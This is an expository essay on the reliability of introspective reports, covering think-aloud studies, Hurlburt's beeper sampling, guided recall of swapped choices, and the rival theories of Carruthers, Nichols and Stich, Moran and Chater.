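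In a 1962 study by Gagné and Smith, people solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which they move discs between pegs. Those who had to state a reason for every move needed fewer moves, and they later did better on a harder version of the puzzle. Wilder and Harvey found that stating the reasons silently helped just as much, so the improvement came from thinking of reasons rather than from saying them aloud.

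People's reports can also match their behaviour closely. In a card-sorting experiment by Dulany and O'Connell, participants stated the rule they were using on each trial. On all but 11 of 34,408 trials, they put the card where they had said they would. This is good evidence that people can report a rule they are about to apply. It is weaker evidence that they know what guides them when nobody asks, because stating a rule may itself have led participants to follow it.

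In *The validity of verbal protocols*, Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989) found that thinking aloud can change how accurately people perform a task. Twenty-four students added three-digit numbers, solved anagrams, chose the gamble with the higher expected payoff, and completed visual patterns. Each student did one task in silence, one while thinking aloud, and two in silence followed by a report of what they had been thinking. Thinking aloud raised accuracy on the gambles by 20 percentage points and lowered it on the addition by 14. It did not significantly affect accuracy on the other two tasks, although the anagrams took 44% longer.

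Ericsson and Simon could explain the result for addition, because speaking may interfere with remembering partial sums. But their theory implied that thinking aloud should not affect performance on the gambles, since the numbers were easy to put into words, and that it was more likely to affect performance on the visual patterns. Russo and colleagues suggest that students may have taken fewer shortcuts with the gambles because someone was listening. Only six students did each task in each of the main conditions, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

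A much larger analysis supports Ericsson and Simon's general claim. In 2011 Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best combined 94 studies with almost 3,500 participants. On average, thinking aloud had no detectable effect on performance, with a correlation of −0.03. Describing or explaining one's thoughts improved performance, and every kind of report tended to slow people down. But an average near zero can hide real effects in particular tasks. For example, the gain on the gambles and the loss on the addition would largely cancel out. So Russo and colleagues' advice to include a silent group with each new task is still sensible.

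Their study also tested reports that people gave immediately after finishing a problem. Students who could see only their answer made fewer statements than those who had thought aloud, from 25% fewer for addition to 74% fewer for the visual patterns, apparently because they had forgotten a great deal within seconds.

Students who could see the original addition problem made more statements than those who had thought aloud, 13.3 per problem compared with 10.1. (The paper's text calls this difference a decrease, but its figures show an increase.) Russo and colleagues suspect that these students were reconstructing steps from the problem in front of them. But some of the extra statements could describe real thoughts that people thinking aloud had no time to mention. The result shows how easily a person could mistake redoing a sum for remembering it, although nobody had a perfect record of the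 students' thinking to check their statements against.

### What this explains about the errors of 1977

Ericsson and Simon thought they could reconcile their account with most of Nisbett and Wilson's evidence. Like Hogarth, they pointed out that some of the questions required comparisons that participants could not make from memory. For example, a reader of the Updike excerpt could not remember how a version she had never read would have moved her.

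Other questions came too late, or were easy to answer without remembering anything. If an experimenter tells a man that he took more shock than average and asks why, the man may not realise that he should search his memory, and it is quicker to think of a likely reason. Ericsson and Simon also point out that in Maier's experiment with the cords, everyone who described reaching the solution in more than one step mentioned the hint. Those who didn't mention it said the solution had come all at once, so the hint may have been in their minds too briefly to remember.

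The two sides agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Nisbett and Wilson allow that people know some things about their own minds, such as their plans and the intermediate results of their thinking. Ericsson and Simon say short-term memory holds these same things, and they do not claim that people can also observe one thought causing another.

The account explains the viewers who disliked the teacher less well. They could have failed to report the influence of their dislike because they never attended to it. But that does not explain why they confidently claimed that his accent had caused the dislike. To explain that, Ericsson and Simon have to add the kind of causal theory that Nisbett and Wilson described.

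They also acknowledge that the studies contain little information about what participants attended to, so they could only speculate about what people might have reported under better conditions. This leaves room for a circular argument, because if a person's report is the only evidence that she attended to something, no failed report can count against the theory. Researchers need separate evidence of attention, such as a record of where she looked.

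Participants in the 2025 choice experiments had to summarise how they had made a hundred choices. Ericsson and Simon distrust this kind of general report, yet the participants described their weights well. Some general reports must therefore be more accurate than Ericsson and Simon's warning suggests, perhaps because a person who repeatedly uses the same rule has many chances to notice it.

### A beeper and an interview

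Hurlburt tries to avoid both forgetting and theorising by asking people about single moments. His participants carry a device that beeps at random during an ordinary day. At each beep, they note what was in their experience just before it, such as a picture, some words or an itch. Within a day, an interviewer goes through a few of these moments with them and tries to separate what they experienced from what they assume about it. Hurlburt finds that people are poor at this at first, so he treats the early interviews as practice.

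The notes meet most of Ericsson and Simon's conditions, since people make them within seconds, about a particular moment, and without explaining why anything happened. The interview comes much later. It could help people describe what they remember or encourage them to add details.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and Hurlburt questioned a participant they call Melanie about her samples for their 2007 book, *Describing Inner Experience?*. Schwitzgebel remained doubtful that such reports are accurate in their details. He thinks people are often wrong even about their present experience. In the 1950s, for example, most Americans in surveys said that they dreamed mainly in black and white, while people before and since have mostly reported colour. He suspects that black-and-white films changed what people said about their dreams, not the dreams themselves. Melanie could similarly have described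 her experiences in terms she had picked up from the interviewers or elsewhere.

Hurlburt agrees that people's general statements about their minds are often wrong. Some participants say they think in words all the time, then find hardly any words in their samples. He takes this as a reason to trust reports of particular moments over generalisations. The participants' surprise suggests that they were not just repeating what they already believed, but it can't show that the new description is right. Different people also describe very different experiences to the same interviewer, so the interviewer can't simply be giving them all his own ideas, though they could still be relying on different ideas of their own.

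Even if every sample were accurate, the method would not show why anyone did anything, since Hurlburt deliberately leaves causes out.

### Guided recall of a swapped choice

Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, used a different interview to recover the steps of a particular choice. The interviewer first asks the participant to return to the moment of choosing, and to see and hear again what she saw and heard then. Slower speech and eyes that drift away from the interviewer are supposed to show that she is reliving it, although people may also look away when imagining something. The interviewer then asks, in increasing detail, what happened next and how she examined a face. The questions should not suggest answers, and the interviewer never asks why.

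The researchers tried this on 30 students in a version of the swapped-photograph experiment, again planning three swaps for each student. For two of the three, the student saw the wrong photograph immediately and explained the choice, as in the original study. For the other, the photograph stayed face down during an interview of 17 to 45 minutes, and the student turned it over afterward.

| When the student noticed | With guided recall | Without guided recall |
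|---|---|---|
| On seeing the photograph | 8 | 5 |
| Later, clearly identifying the photograph | 9 | 4 |
| Later, with weaker signs of having noticed | 3 | 7 |
| Never | 5 | 32 |
| Total | 25 | 48 |

Elsewhere the paper gives the totals as 24 and 46. The overall detection rates of 80% and 33% include swaps that students mentioned only when the researchers questioned them at the end or revealed the trick. Students noticed 32% of the swaps when they turned the photograph over after guided recall, compared with 10% without an interview.

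Students did not know which choices would lead to an interview, and they had not spent longer on those choices on average, so the difference probably arose after they had chosen. They seem to have remembered more about their choices than they reported when simply asked for reasons, which fits Ericsson and Simon's view that people often answer without consulting their memories.

The interviewer, however, knew about the swap. Petitmengin and colleagues kept this arrangement partly because the original study had used it. They also checked that the interviewer had not suggested anything about the faces, and argued that an interviewer who hoped students would notice the swap could only try harder to help them remember. But an interviewer can show without words that something is wrong with a photograph. Using an interviewer who did not know whether the experimenter had swapped the photograph could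 have reduced this problem. Half an hour of questions about one choice may also have made students suspicious of it.

A bigger concern is that the interview could have helped students recognise the swap without helping them remember how they had made the choice. During the interview they repeatedly pictured the face they had chosen, while students without an interview had the wrong face in front of them as they spoke. A person can remember a face perfectly and still invent her reasons for liking it, so the higher detection rate is not enough to support Petitmengin and colleagues' inference that the students' descriptions of their choices also came from reliable memories.

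The descriptions are very detailed. Students took about three seconds to choose, but their reports averaged 2,900 words after guided recall, compared with 208 without it. Several described laying one face over the other in their minds like tracing paper. One said that her right foot had wanted to step back. Critics say such interviews create the experiences they report. That could have happened here, because a student who pictures both faces again can compare them again, and may then describe the new comparison as the original one.

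One result suggests that the descriptions were not all invented. Students who described an immediate choice had taken 1.2 seconds on average, while those who described having trouble deciding had taken 4.5 seconds. But a student could have noticed how long she took without remembering the steps. Petitmengin and colleagues suggest a better test, comparing reports with recordings of eye movements. If a student says she looked clockwise around a face, a recording could show whether she did.

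Bitbol and Petitmengin (2013), in *On the possibility and reality of introspection*, concede that a person's report may be flawed if readers take it as a complete and objective account of her cognitive processes. They argue that the dispute depends partly on what each side expects from introspection. A report may be useful as a description of experience even if it leaves out much of the process. But if a person wants to know why she chose a particular face or flat, her report must also be right about the process.

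### Missing one's thoughts through inattention

Adam Morris, who led the 2025 choice experiments, suggests that ordinary reports leave so much out because people miss many of their own mental processes. In *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind*, Morris (2025) calls this internal inattentional blindness and compares it to a famous experiment in which people busy watching a ball game failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit walk through the scene. If he is right, many of these processes are unconscious only because people attend to something else, and people could learn to notice them with training.

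Someone may estimate how common murder is by how easily examples come to mind, without realising that she is doing this. Morris thinks she might learn to notice herself recalling examples, or how easily they come, but probably not how her memory finds them. He leaves open whether, before she learned this, she was wholly unaware of these events or was dimly aware of them and forgot.

Ericsson and Simon also hold that people can't report what they did not attend to. Morris adds that people could learn to attend to more of their mental events. He thinks this would be difficult because these events can last only tenths or hundredths of a second, are often faint, and happen while a person needs her attention for something else. She may also dislike what she finds. These difficulties could explain why MacCoun's participants did not become more accurate when he told them to pay careful attention,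 although the same result would also be expected if there were nothing more to notice.

The evidence for training is thin, as Morris admits. People in therapy and people who meditate often say that they have become more aware of their thoughts, but they may instead have acquired new beliefs about themselves. Morris does find some suggestive experiments. Hahn and colleagues found that when people attended to their spontaneous reactions to different social groups, they could predict their results on a test that infers attitudes from how quickly they sort words and pictures. This is evidence that attention can help people report a reaction, but the experiment used a cue rather than long training.

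Carpenter and colleagues trained people to judge their own accuracy. After each perceptual judgment, participants rated their confidence and then received feedback on how well it matched their accuracy. They improved, and the improvement carried over to a memory task. But they may have learned to use clues such as how long an answer took, which would improve their inference rather than their observation. Morris also cites studies in which people's reports of inner speech and other experiences matched measurements of brain activity more closely after guided interviews, and one in which people with epilepsy said they had become better at predicting their seizures. None of these studies directly tested whether attention makes an unnoticed reasoning process observable.

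Morris suggests testing this with the mere exposure effect, people's tendency to like things more after seeing them repeatedly. People usually deny that familiarity influenced them and credit some other feature. Researchers could train them to notice a feeling of familiarity, then check whether they report its influence more accurately. A trainee would have to identify which of her judgments familiarity affected, and do so better than an outsider who knew about the effect and had seen the same pictures and ratings. A general statement that familiarity affects her would not be enough, because she could have learned that from a book.

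Ericsson and Simon's account suggests that the researchers would also need to measure whether familiarity still influenced a trainee as much as it had before the training. Asking people to report something they would normally ignore can change how they think, as it did with the Tower of Hanoi. A trainee who looks for a feeling of familiarity may start to discount it or rely on it more. Her report could then be accurate about her judgments after the training but reveal little about how she made them before.

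## The theory that people interpret themselves as they interpret others

If the philosopher Peter Carruthers is right, there are limits to what the training Morris hopes for could reveal. He thinks that people can notice the words they say to themselves, the pictures they imagine and some of their feelings, but never their judgments or decisions. To know what they have judged or decided, they have to interpret those words, pictures and feelings, much as they interpret what other people say and do.

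Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know their own plans and evaluations, but Carruthers thinks people infer these too. If he is right, the woman who rented the bright flat had to infer that she had decided to take it, as well as why.

### One faculty and its evidence

Carruthers (2011), in *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive*, calls this the Interpretive Sensory-Access theory. It is about propositional attitudes, which are mental states whose content can be put into a sentence, such as believing that the rent is fair, wanting it to fall or deciding to pay it.

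His first premise is that people use a single "mindreading" faculty to work out everyone's attitudes, including their own. When a guest looks at the clock and reaches for her coat, her host uses this faculty to conclude that she wants to go home.

He also claims that this faculty receives only sensory information. In his account, the brain broadcasts the sights, sounds, inner speech and mental images a person is attending to, so that many mental systems can use them at once. It does not broadcast judgments or decisions. A judgment may cause a sentence in inner speech, but the sentence is not the judgment, just as saying "I'm tired" is not the same as being tired. The faculty therefore has to infer the judgment from the sentence and whatever else is available.

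On this theory, a person still has more evidence about herself than outsiders do, because nobody else hears her inner speech. Carruthers can therefore accept that the deciders in the housing experiments described their choices better than observers who had watched every choice, since the deciders had more to interpret. The experiments could have ruled out his theory only if the observers had also had access to the deciders' inner speech and images.

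In *How we know our own minds* (2009), Carruthers still accepts that people can introspect what they perceive and imagine. Langland-Hassan, in *Metacognition without introspection* (2009), thinks this concedes too much, because a faculty that can work out what other people see could also work out what its owner sees without special access.

### "I'll leave now"

Suppose a woman at a party hears herself say inwardly, "I'll leave now." This could be a decision, a prediction, a wish or a rehearsal of what she will tell the host, and the words would be the same in each case. But she is tired, she has just looked at the clock, and her last train goes in twenty minutes. Her mindreading faculty uses these facts to interpret the words as a decision. She does not notice any other interpretations, so it simply seems to her that she has decided to leave.

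She may have decided before the sentence formed, in which case the sentence is an effect of a decision she never observed. Or she may have settled nothing until she heard it. Carruthers thinks that even then the sentence is not a decision, because a decision to leave should lead to leaving without any further reasoning about whether to go. The sentence leads her to leave only because she takes it for a decision and wants to do what she has decided. If she had taken it for a rehearsal, she might have stayed. For such reasons, Carruthers concludes that there are hardly any conscious attitudes and no conscious agency.

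One could answer that saying the sentence and taking it for a decision is how people decide consciously. "I promise" also works only because people take it for a promise, and nobody concludes that the real promise happens somewhere other than in saying it. The dispute is partly about what to call a decision. But however the word is used, Carruthers's account implies that the woman could hear the sentence, sincerely believe that she had decided, and be wrong. If she is still on the sofa an hour later, she cannot tell from remembering the sentence whether she decided and then changed her mind or never decided at all.

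### Why interpretation would feel direct

People often interpret others without noticing. A listener hears a friend's complaint as a complaint and does not first hear a string of sounds. But when the words are ambiguous, or a misunderstanding would be costly, the listener slows down and wonders what the friend meant. Carruthers thinks this rarely happens with one's own inner speech, because the mindreading faculty contains two shortcuts:

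1. If someone thinks she is in a mental state, she is in it.
2. If someone thinks she is not in a mental state, she is not in it.

Under these rules, the woman at the party has no reason to question her first interpretation, because if she thinks she has decided, she concludes that she has. The rules would also explain why so many philosophers believed that people could not be wrong about their own thoughts. Carruthers arrives at the rules by asking what would make a mindreading faculty quick and useful, not from an experiment. Interpretation could feel direct if people follow them, but observation would feel direct too, so the feeling is not evidence for either.

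A philosopher who responded to Carruthers's essay raised a different problem. Suppose someone says to herself that university fees should not rise, and concludes that she believes it. She seems to need some reason to think that what she says to herself usually matches her beliefs. She could have checked this only if she had sometimes known her beliefs in another way, so interpretation appears to depend on the direct access it was supposed to replace.

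The objection is strongest if interpretation is an argument that the person herself has to justify. Carruthers describes a fast, unconscious process, which could be reliable even if the person has never checked it, just as most people can recognise a voice on the telephone without being able to justify how they do it. He still has to explain how the process became reliable. It could have become so through its effects on behaviour, since a child who mistakes her wishes for plans will repeatedly fail to do what she expected and could learn from those errors.

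### A separate monitor

Nichols and Stich, in *Reading One's Own Mind*, think that people have a simpler way to know their own attitudes. They distinguish between detecting a mental state and reasoning about it. If a man realises that his wife wants ice cream, he has detected a desire. If he predicts that she will walk to the corner shop, he is reasoning about it. In their view, people use a theory of mind, a body of knowledge about how minds work, to detect and reason about other people's mental states. People also use it to reason about their own mental states, but they detect those states with a separate monitoring mechanism.

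When a person believes that the shop is closed, this mechanism copies that belief, puts "I believe that" in front of it, and stores the result as a new belief. It does the same for desires and intentions with "I want" or "I intend". It needs no evidence about behaviour and no theory. On this view, the woman at the party can know that she intends to leave without interpreting a sentence.

The distinction also lets Nichols and Stich accept most of what Nisbett and Wilson found. The people who took stronger shocks after swallowing a pill were wrong about what had caused their behaviour, which people work out by reasoning, but they did not misreport a present belief. Carruthers complains that theorists who believe in both direct access and self-interpretation have never explained when people use each one. Nichols and Stich have at least a partial answer, that people observe what they think and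 infer why.

Nichols and Stich's main argument against self-interpretation is that people can sit still and report accurately on their thoughts. In an experiment by Hamilton and Sanford, people judged whether two letters, such as R and P, were in alphabetical order. Afterwards they reported running through part of the alphabet, such as L to T, and the number of letters they reported correlated with the time they had taken. Nichols and Stich think it absurd to suppose that the participants inferred these letters from their own behaviour.

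This is a good argument against the view that people's only evidence about their own minds is their behaviour. It does little to refute Carruthers, because a person who recites the alphabet silently can hear it in her inner speech. Nichols and Stich considered a theory with some extra private evidence, but dismissed it because its supporters had barely described that evidence. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, for example, had called it "the Cartesian buzz". Carruthers identifies the evidence as inner speech and imagery.

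### Making up one's mind

Both accounts treat a belief as something already there for a person to find. A third view starts from the way people usually answer questions about their beliefs. In 1982 the philosopher Gareth Evans observed that someone who is asked whether she thinks there will be a third world war considers the state of the world, not the state of her mind. If she concludes that there will be a war, she can say that she believes so. Philosophers call this transparency, because she looks through the question about her mind to a question about the world. (Carruthers uses "transparent" differently. According to *The Opacity of Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he means any access that does not involve interpretation.)

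Richard Moran developed the idea in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001). Suppose the woman's friend asks whether she thinks her rent is fair. She compares it with other rents in the street and concludes that it is. In Moran's view, she has made up her mind rather than detected a belief. He thinks she can speak with authority about what she believes because it is up to her to settle the question.

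Moran contrasts this with a person who learns about a belief from a therapist. The therapist may convince her that she believes her brother betrayed her, although when she considers what he did, she finds no reason to think he betrayed her. She may be right that she has the belief, but she knows about it only as she might know about someone else's. A perfect monitor would leave her in much the same position, because detecting the belief would not make her prepared to defend it.

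Transparency has clear limits as a general account of self-knowledge. In an example from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, a fan cannot find out whether he hopes his team won yesterday by asking himself whether it won. Nichols and Stich add questions such as "What are you thinking about?" and "How did you figure that out?", which also have no matching question about the world. And if a person makes up her mind when asked, her answer may not reveal what she believed a minute earlier.

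Moran's view does apply to reasons. If the friend asks the woman why she thinks the rent is fair, she can cite the rents next door. These are the grounds on which she would defend her belief, but they need not have caused it. The viewers who disliked the teacher could sincerely give his accent as a ground for disliking him, although they found the accent irritating because they disliked him.

None of the three views therefore says that a person directly knows why she chose something. Carruthers thinks she infers both the choice and its causes, and Nichols and Stich think she infers only the causes. Moran describes how she can speak for her reasons, which is different from discovering what moved her. Nichols and Stich disagree with Carruthers about how she knows the steps of her thinking. They could say that she detects each conscious thought as it comes, while he would say that she hears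 or pictures something and interprets it.

### Opinions that change when somebody asks

*The Interpretive-Sensory Access Theory of Self-Knowledge* (Rimkevičius, 2020) reports Carruthers's claim that his theory explains all but a few earlier findings and also makes new predictions. One of these earlier findings is that students who freely wrote essays against their own views changed their opinions. Bem's explanation was that they inferred their opinions from the essays. Carruthers thinks the students also feel bad about what they have done and choose the answer that makes them feel better.

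He cites experiments in which the bad feeling disappeared once people had expressed a view that fitted their essay. When experimenters offered several ways to feel better, people used whichever came first. Students who had called tuition fees very important a few weeks earlier said the issue hardly mattered if they were asked about its importance first. They then reported the same opposition to higher fees as before.

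Carruthers argues that a direct question should bring the student's real belief to mind. If she could observe that belief, she would notice that her answer was false, and lying should make her feel worse. Since she feels better, she presumably can't observe the belief.

But the student may really change her mind as she answers. She has just been thinking of arguments for higher fees, and she has a motive to find them convincing. If Moran is right, the question prompts her to make up her mind again, and her answer may be true of the belief she now forms. Carruthers sees no plausible way for a question to produce a new belief so conveniently. The Swedish voters who still leaned towards their altered answers a week later suggest that such changes can be real, though the voters' own answers could have caused them. The essay experiments are therefore good evidence that people don't read off a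 fixed, stored opinion, but weaker evidence that they don't know what they think when they speak.

### Children's mistakes about their own minds

Gopnik used children's mistakes to argue that people know their own minds through a theory. In an experiment she ran with Janet Astington, children saw a candy box and then discovered that it contained pencils. Three-year-olds often said that another child who had not looked inside would expect pencils. They also tended to say that they had expected pencils from the start. The two mistakes were correlated, as one would expect if children used the same immature theory to answer both questions.

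Children could even be wrong about whether they had just been hungry. Gopnik and Virginia Slaughter asked hungry children at a daycare centre whether they were hungry, let them eat as much as they wanted, and then asked whether they had been hungry before the snack. Between 30 and 40% of the three-year-olds said no.

However, these questions are all about the past, even if only a few minutes ago. A child could have observed her belief about the candy box correctly and then replaced it in memory with what she now knew. To test this, Tamsin German and Alan Leslie had children hide a biscuit, which someone then moved, so the children later searched in the wrong place. Children who then watched a video of their own search were much more likely to explain it by a false belief than children who watched another child make the same mistake. If both groups had relied only on the same faulty theory,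 they should have been equally likely to give that explanation.

On several other tasks too, children answer more accurately about themselves than about other people. After changing seats with an experimenter, 75% of three-year-olds could say how a drawing of a turtle had looked from their first seat. In an earlier study, only 33 to 50% could say how it looked to someone sitting opposite. On another task, over 80% remembered which of two things they had imagined first, a blue dog or a red balloon. But when three-year-olds watched television characters sit on a bench and pretend to be on an aeroplane, 90% said that the characters were thinking about sitting on a bench. Nichols and Stich acknowledge that the last two tasks differ too much for an exact comparison.

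Nichols and Stich conclude that the developmental evidence counts against Gopnik's theory. It counts less against that of Carruthers, who thinks it can't settle the matter. His theory allows children to judge their own mental states more accurately than other people's, because a child who has imagined a blue dog has seen the image, and a child who has looked at a turtle has seen the turtle.

Transparency could explain another of the results. In a study by Heinz Wimmer and colleagues, three-year-olds who had or had not looked into a box could say whether they knew what was in it, but were worse at saying whether another child knew. To answer about herself, a child only has to ask what is in the box and see whether an answer comes to mind.

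Three-year-olds have more trouble saying where their knowledge came from. They often say they saw what was in a drawer when somebody had told them, and they make similar mistakes about other people. Most four-year-olds get both right. Gopnik's theory and the monitoring account both predict this, because the source of a belief is part of its history and has to be worked out. The children may also have misunderstood the question "How do you know?" But the result doesn't support the idea that people can simply observe what caused their beliefs.

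### Knowing oneself without knowing others

If people have a separate monitor, damage to it should leave their understanding of others intact, and people who have trouble understanding others should still be able to report their own thoughts. Nichols and Stich think both occur. Autistic people often have difficulty working out what others believe, yet many describe their own thoughts vividly. Some people with schizophrenia feel that an outside force controls their movements or removes their thoughts. In studies by Chris Frith and Rhiannon Corcoran, patients with such experiences answered questions about other people's minds quite well.

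The evidence about autism includes interviews by Hurlburt and two colleagues with three adults who had Asperger's syndrome, then the name for one form of autism. One of them, Robert, reported picturing a new key turning in a lock as he tried to work out why it would not open. But all three had passed simple tests of understanding other minds, so they did not lack that ability. The one who did worst on the tests was also the only one who could not report any experience at the beeps, although he could discuss his current experience in the interviews. Robert's thought was also a mental picture, and Carruthers accepts that people can introspect those.

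The patients with schizophrenia are not a clear case either. One said that a vacuum extractor had sucked out his thoughts about his mother. He evidently knew what he had been thinking about but was wrong about where the thoughts had gone. His problem may be in recognising his thoughts and actions as his own, not in detecting them. Hurlburt also found that two patients could not describe their inner experience while they had symptoms, but a severe episode can disrupt attention, memory and speech as well. Carruthers disputes both halves of the argument. A convincing case would be a person who reliably fails to understand others' decisions but accurately reports her own when she has no words or images to infer them from.

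### Thoughts without words or images

Hurlburt's participants sometimes report that, at the beep, they were wondering or deciding something definite without any words, images or other symbols. If they are right, they knew what they were thinking without any of the evidence that Carruthers says they need.

Carruthers can reply that they could still interpret their surroundings and behaviour. A driver who is looking at a nearly empty fuel gauge when the beeper sounds may conclude, without having observed the thought, that she was wondering whether to stop for petrol. Her passenger might have guessed the same. She may also have had a few inner words and forgotten them, which can happen within a second.

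The reply is much less convincing when the thought has nothing to do with the situation. If the driver was wondering whether her sister had forgiven her, she could not have inferred that from the fuel gauge. Hurlburt's reports can't show how often people are right about such thoughts, because nobody has an independent record of them.

### Confidence and the feeling of knowing

Researchers can much more easily check one kind of self-knowledge, the feeling of knowing a name that one can't recall at the moment. One explanation is that people directly detect the name in memory. The psychologist Asher Koriat argues that they infer that they know the name from cues, such as how familiar the question is, how much comes to mind, and how easily it comes. On his account, recalling a few letters of the wrong name can strengthen the feeling, just as recalling a few letters of the right one can.

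In 1992 Lynne Reder and Frank Ritter used arithmetic to test where the feeling of knowing an answer comes from. People saw a problem and had 850 milliseconds to choose between recalling the answer and working it out. A correct answer earned 50 points if recalled and 5 if calculated. Some problems came up many times, so people learned the answers and chose recall more often. Reder and Ritter then kept the familiar numbers but changed the operation, so someone who had practised 29 + 32 might now see 29 × 32. People still tended to choose recall, although they had never learned the answer. Their feeling of knowing came from the familiar numbers.

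Cues can also mislead people. Aaron Benjamin, Robert Bjork and Bennett Schwartz (1998) asked people 20 easy general-knowledge questions and had them predict which answers they would later recall without the questions. People expected to remember the answers that had come quickly, but they remembered more of those that had come slowly. If they had been detecting the strength of their memories, their predictions should not have been the opposite of what happened.

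These experiments support the view that people infer their own reasoning, but not specifically Carruthers's version of it. A feeling of ease can raise confidence without any faculty for reading minds. In a 2001 study by Robert Hampton, rhesus monkeys that could decline some memory tests were more accurate on tests they chose than on tests they had to take. The monkeys apparently used some sign of how well they remembered, and they probably were not applying a theory of beliefs to themselves.

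Confidence in a choice may be closer to observation. In *Confidence in value-based choice*, De Martino, Fleming and colleagues (2012) used a model in which the comparison between two options develops over time. Suppose, to simplify, that a person chooses a flat as soon as the evidence for it reaches 10. She should be confident if the evidence for the other flat is then at 3, but not if it is at 9. The researchers concluded that confidence reflects how this comparison developed. They also found that people differed in how closely their confidence followed their accuracy, and the strength of the connection between two regions at the front of the brain predicted these differences.

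On this account, the state of the decision itself affects how confident a person feels, and she does not need a theory about people like her. She may also notice how long she took, which an outsider could measure too. But even if she observes that the choice was close, she does not learn whether the light or the rent decided it.

### Telling fast interpretation from observation

Carruthers predicts that people's knowledge of their own attitudes comes quickly and feels direct, so neither feature can distinguish his theory from its rivals. Accuracy can't either when a person's inner speech and circumstances suggest the right answer. To tell the theories apart, researchers need cases in which this evidence suggests one attitude and the person has another.

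Researchers could look for people who have the same inner words, images and feelings in the same situation but whose later behaviour shows they made different decisions. If these people can say what they decided, and outsiders with all the same evidence can't, observation is the better explanation. If people's reports match a misleading inner sentence while their behaviour matches what they decided, they are interpreting themselves.

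Such matches would be hard to find, but an experiment could approximate them. While making simple choices, some people could repeat a syllable to block inner speech and follow a moving pattern to interfere with imagery. Others would do equally demanding tasks that leave speech and imagery free. If Carruthers is right, disrupting inner speech and imagery should make people worse at reporting what they have decided, even when they carry out the decision as well as before. If people instead have a separate monitor for their decisions, the disruption should not affect their reports.

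Both sides would have to state in advance which results would count against them. Otherwise Carruthers could attribute an accurate report to some faint image that the task failed to block, and his opponents could claim that an inaccurate report occurred because the task disturbed the monitor.

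## The flat-mind view that no hidden thoughts await discovery

Carruthers and his opponents disagree about how a woman finds out that she has decided to leave a party, but they agree that there can be a decision for her to discover. Nick Chater denies this. In *The Mind Is Flat* (2018), he writes that nobody "has ever been guided by inner beliefs or desires", and puts these in the same class as evil spirits and guardian angels.

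Nisbett and Wilson hold that the process behind a choice is real but hidden, while Carruthers holds that judgments and decisions are real but known only by interpretation. On both accounts, a person's explanation of herself can be right or wrong about something in her mind. Chater thinks there is nothing in her mind for the explanation to be right about. He calls such explanations "creations in the moment" and considers common-sense psychology wrong altogether, not just in its details.

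### Anna Karenina in the sanatorium

In Tolstoy's novel, Anna Karenina throws herself under a train. Readers can argue about whether she despaired of her lover, couldn't bear her exclusion from society or acted on a theatrical impulse, but nothing beyond the text can settle the argument, because she is fictional. Chater imagines a real Anna who survives and answers at once when someone questions her in a Swiss sanatorium. In his view, she would be making up a story that fits her words and actions, just as readers do.

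Some stories fit better than others. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 75*, a podcast interview, Chater says it would be easy to answer a reader who blamed Anna's death on her distress at the misery of the serfs, since she shows no such concern in the rest of the book. But he denies that any further fact about her motive makes one of the good stories the true one.

The example explains the claim but gives little reason to believe it. Tolstoy's Anna is fictional, so she has no brain that could hold motives, but something in a real woman's brain and past would have made her jump. Readers can invent motives for a fictional character, so people could be inventing their own, but Chater needs experiments to show that they are.

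### How much people see at once

Chater begins with vision, because he thinks all thought is an extension of perception and because people are plainly wrong about how much they see. Most readers feel they see a whole page of words. In the 1970s the psychologist Keith Rayner tracked people's eyes as they read from a screen, and had a computer change the text as their eyes moved. As Chater describes it, the computer showed about 15 real characters, five to the left of where the reader was looking and ten to the right, and replaced everything else with Xs. Someone looking over a reader's shoulder would have seen a small patch of words jumping across a row of Xs, but the readers noticed nothing strange.

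Eye-movement researchers have reproduced this result many times, though their usual estimate for English is a little wider, at up to about 15 characters to the right of the fixation point alone.

Chater's explanation is that whenever a reader wonders about a word, she looks at it and has the answer in a fraction of a second, so she feels she knew it all along. He thinks people make the same mistake about their motives. If a friend asks the woman with the bright flat why she took it, she thinks of an answer at once and assumes it was already in her mind.

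But the reader gets her answers from a text that exists whether or not she is looking at it. The experiment shows that a quick answer need not have been in her mind beforehand, but not that it came from nowhere. Chater accepts this, saying that the world is solid and consistent but that there is no inner world to match it. His evidence against an inner world is that people's accounts of themselves are patchy and contradictory. For example, someone who feels that she can picture a tiger perfectly well usually can't say how the stripes on its legs join those on its body, or that its belly is white. Her image evidently contains much less than she thought, although the test gives little reason to doubt that she believes tigers have stripes.

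### One search at a time

Chater argues that because neurons are slow, large networks of them have to cooperate on each problem, and one network can't work on two problems at once without mixing up their signals. He concludes that we think one step at a time, several steps a second, and that nothing like thought continues in the background.

This conflicts with a famous piece of introspection by the mathematician Henri Poincaré. He would struggle with a problem for days, give up, and then suddenly see the solution while doing something else. He believed that his unconscious mind had been working on it. In Nautilus' *There Is No Such Thing as Unconscious Thought* (2018), an extract from the book, Chater replies that a break helps people forget the approach that had trapped them. People who stare at a blotchy picture of a Dalmatian also see the dog suddenly, even though they never looked away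 and so had no time for background work. Chater adds that nobody who has failed to multiply 17 by 17 later finds the answer, 289, suddenly coming to mind, because sudden solutions come only to problems that a person can at least partly solve with a single fresh look.

Chater tested a simpler kind of background work with Elizabeth Maylor and Greg Jones. They gave people four minutes to name as many foods, countries, or items from either category as they could. Suppose a woman names 30 foods in the first two minutes but only 10 more in the next two, and would do equally well with countries. If she can name both, she can spend two minutes on each and reach 60, compared with 40 for one category. So switching helps even if she searches for only one thing at a time. But if part of her mind had been collecting countries while she named foods, she would have some ready when she switched and should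 get past 60.

People did no better than the researchers predicted they would if they ran one search at a time and switched between searches as well as possible. A second experiment, in which people recalled events from their own lives, gave the same result. Other researchers have reported that people can sometimes retrieve two memories at once in other tasks, so the limit may not apply to every kind of search.

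Naming foods is also very different from doing mathematics. For harder problems, Chater relies on studies in which people return to unsolved anagrams after a break. He says that the break improves their performance only slightly, and that a longer one hardly helps. If people were solving anagrams unconsciously during the break, they should solve more after a longer one. He accepts that sleep may help, but attributes this to a more thorough fresh start.

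### Feelings as readings of the body

A person on a high ledge and a sprinter on the starting blocks may both have a pounding heart, but only the person on the ledge calls it fear. In Nautilus' *This Man Says the Mind Has No Depths* (2018), Chater says that emotions are interpretations of such bodily states in light of the situation, and do not exist before we make those interpretations.

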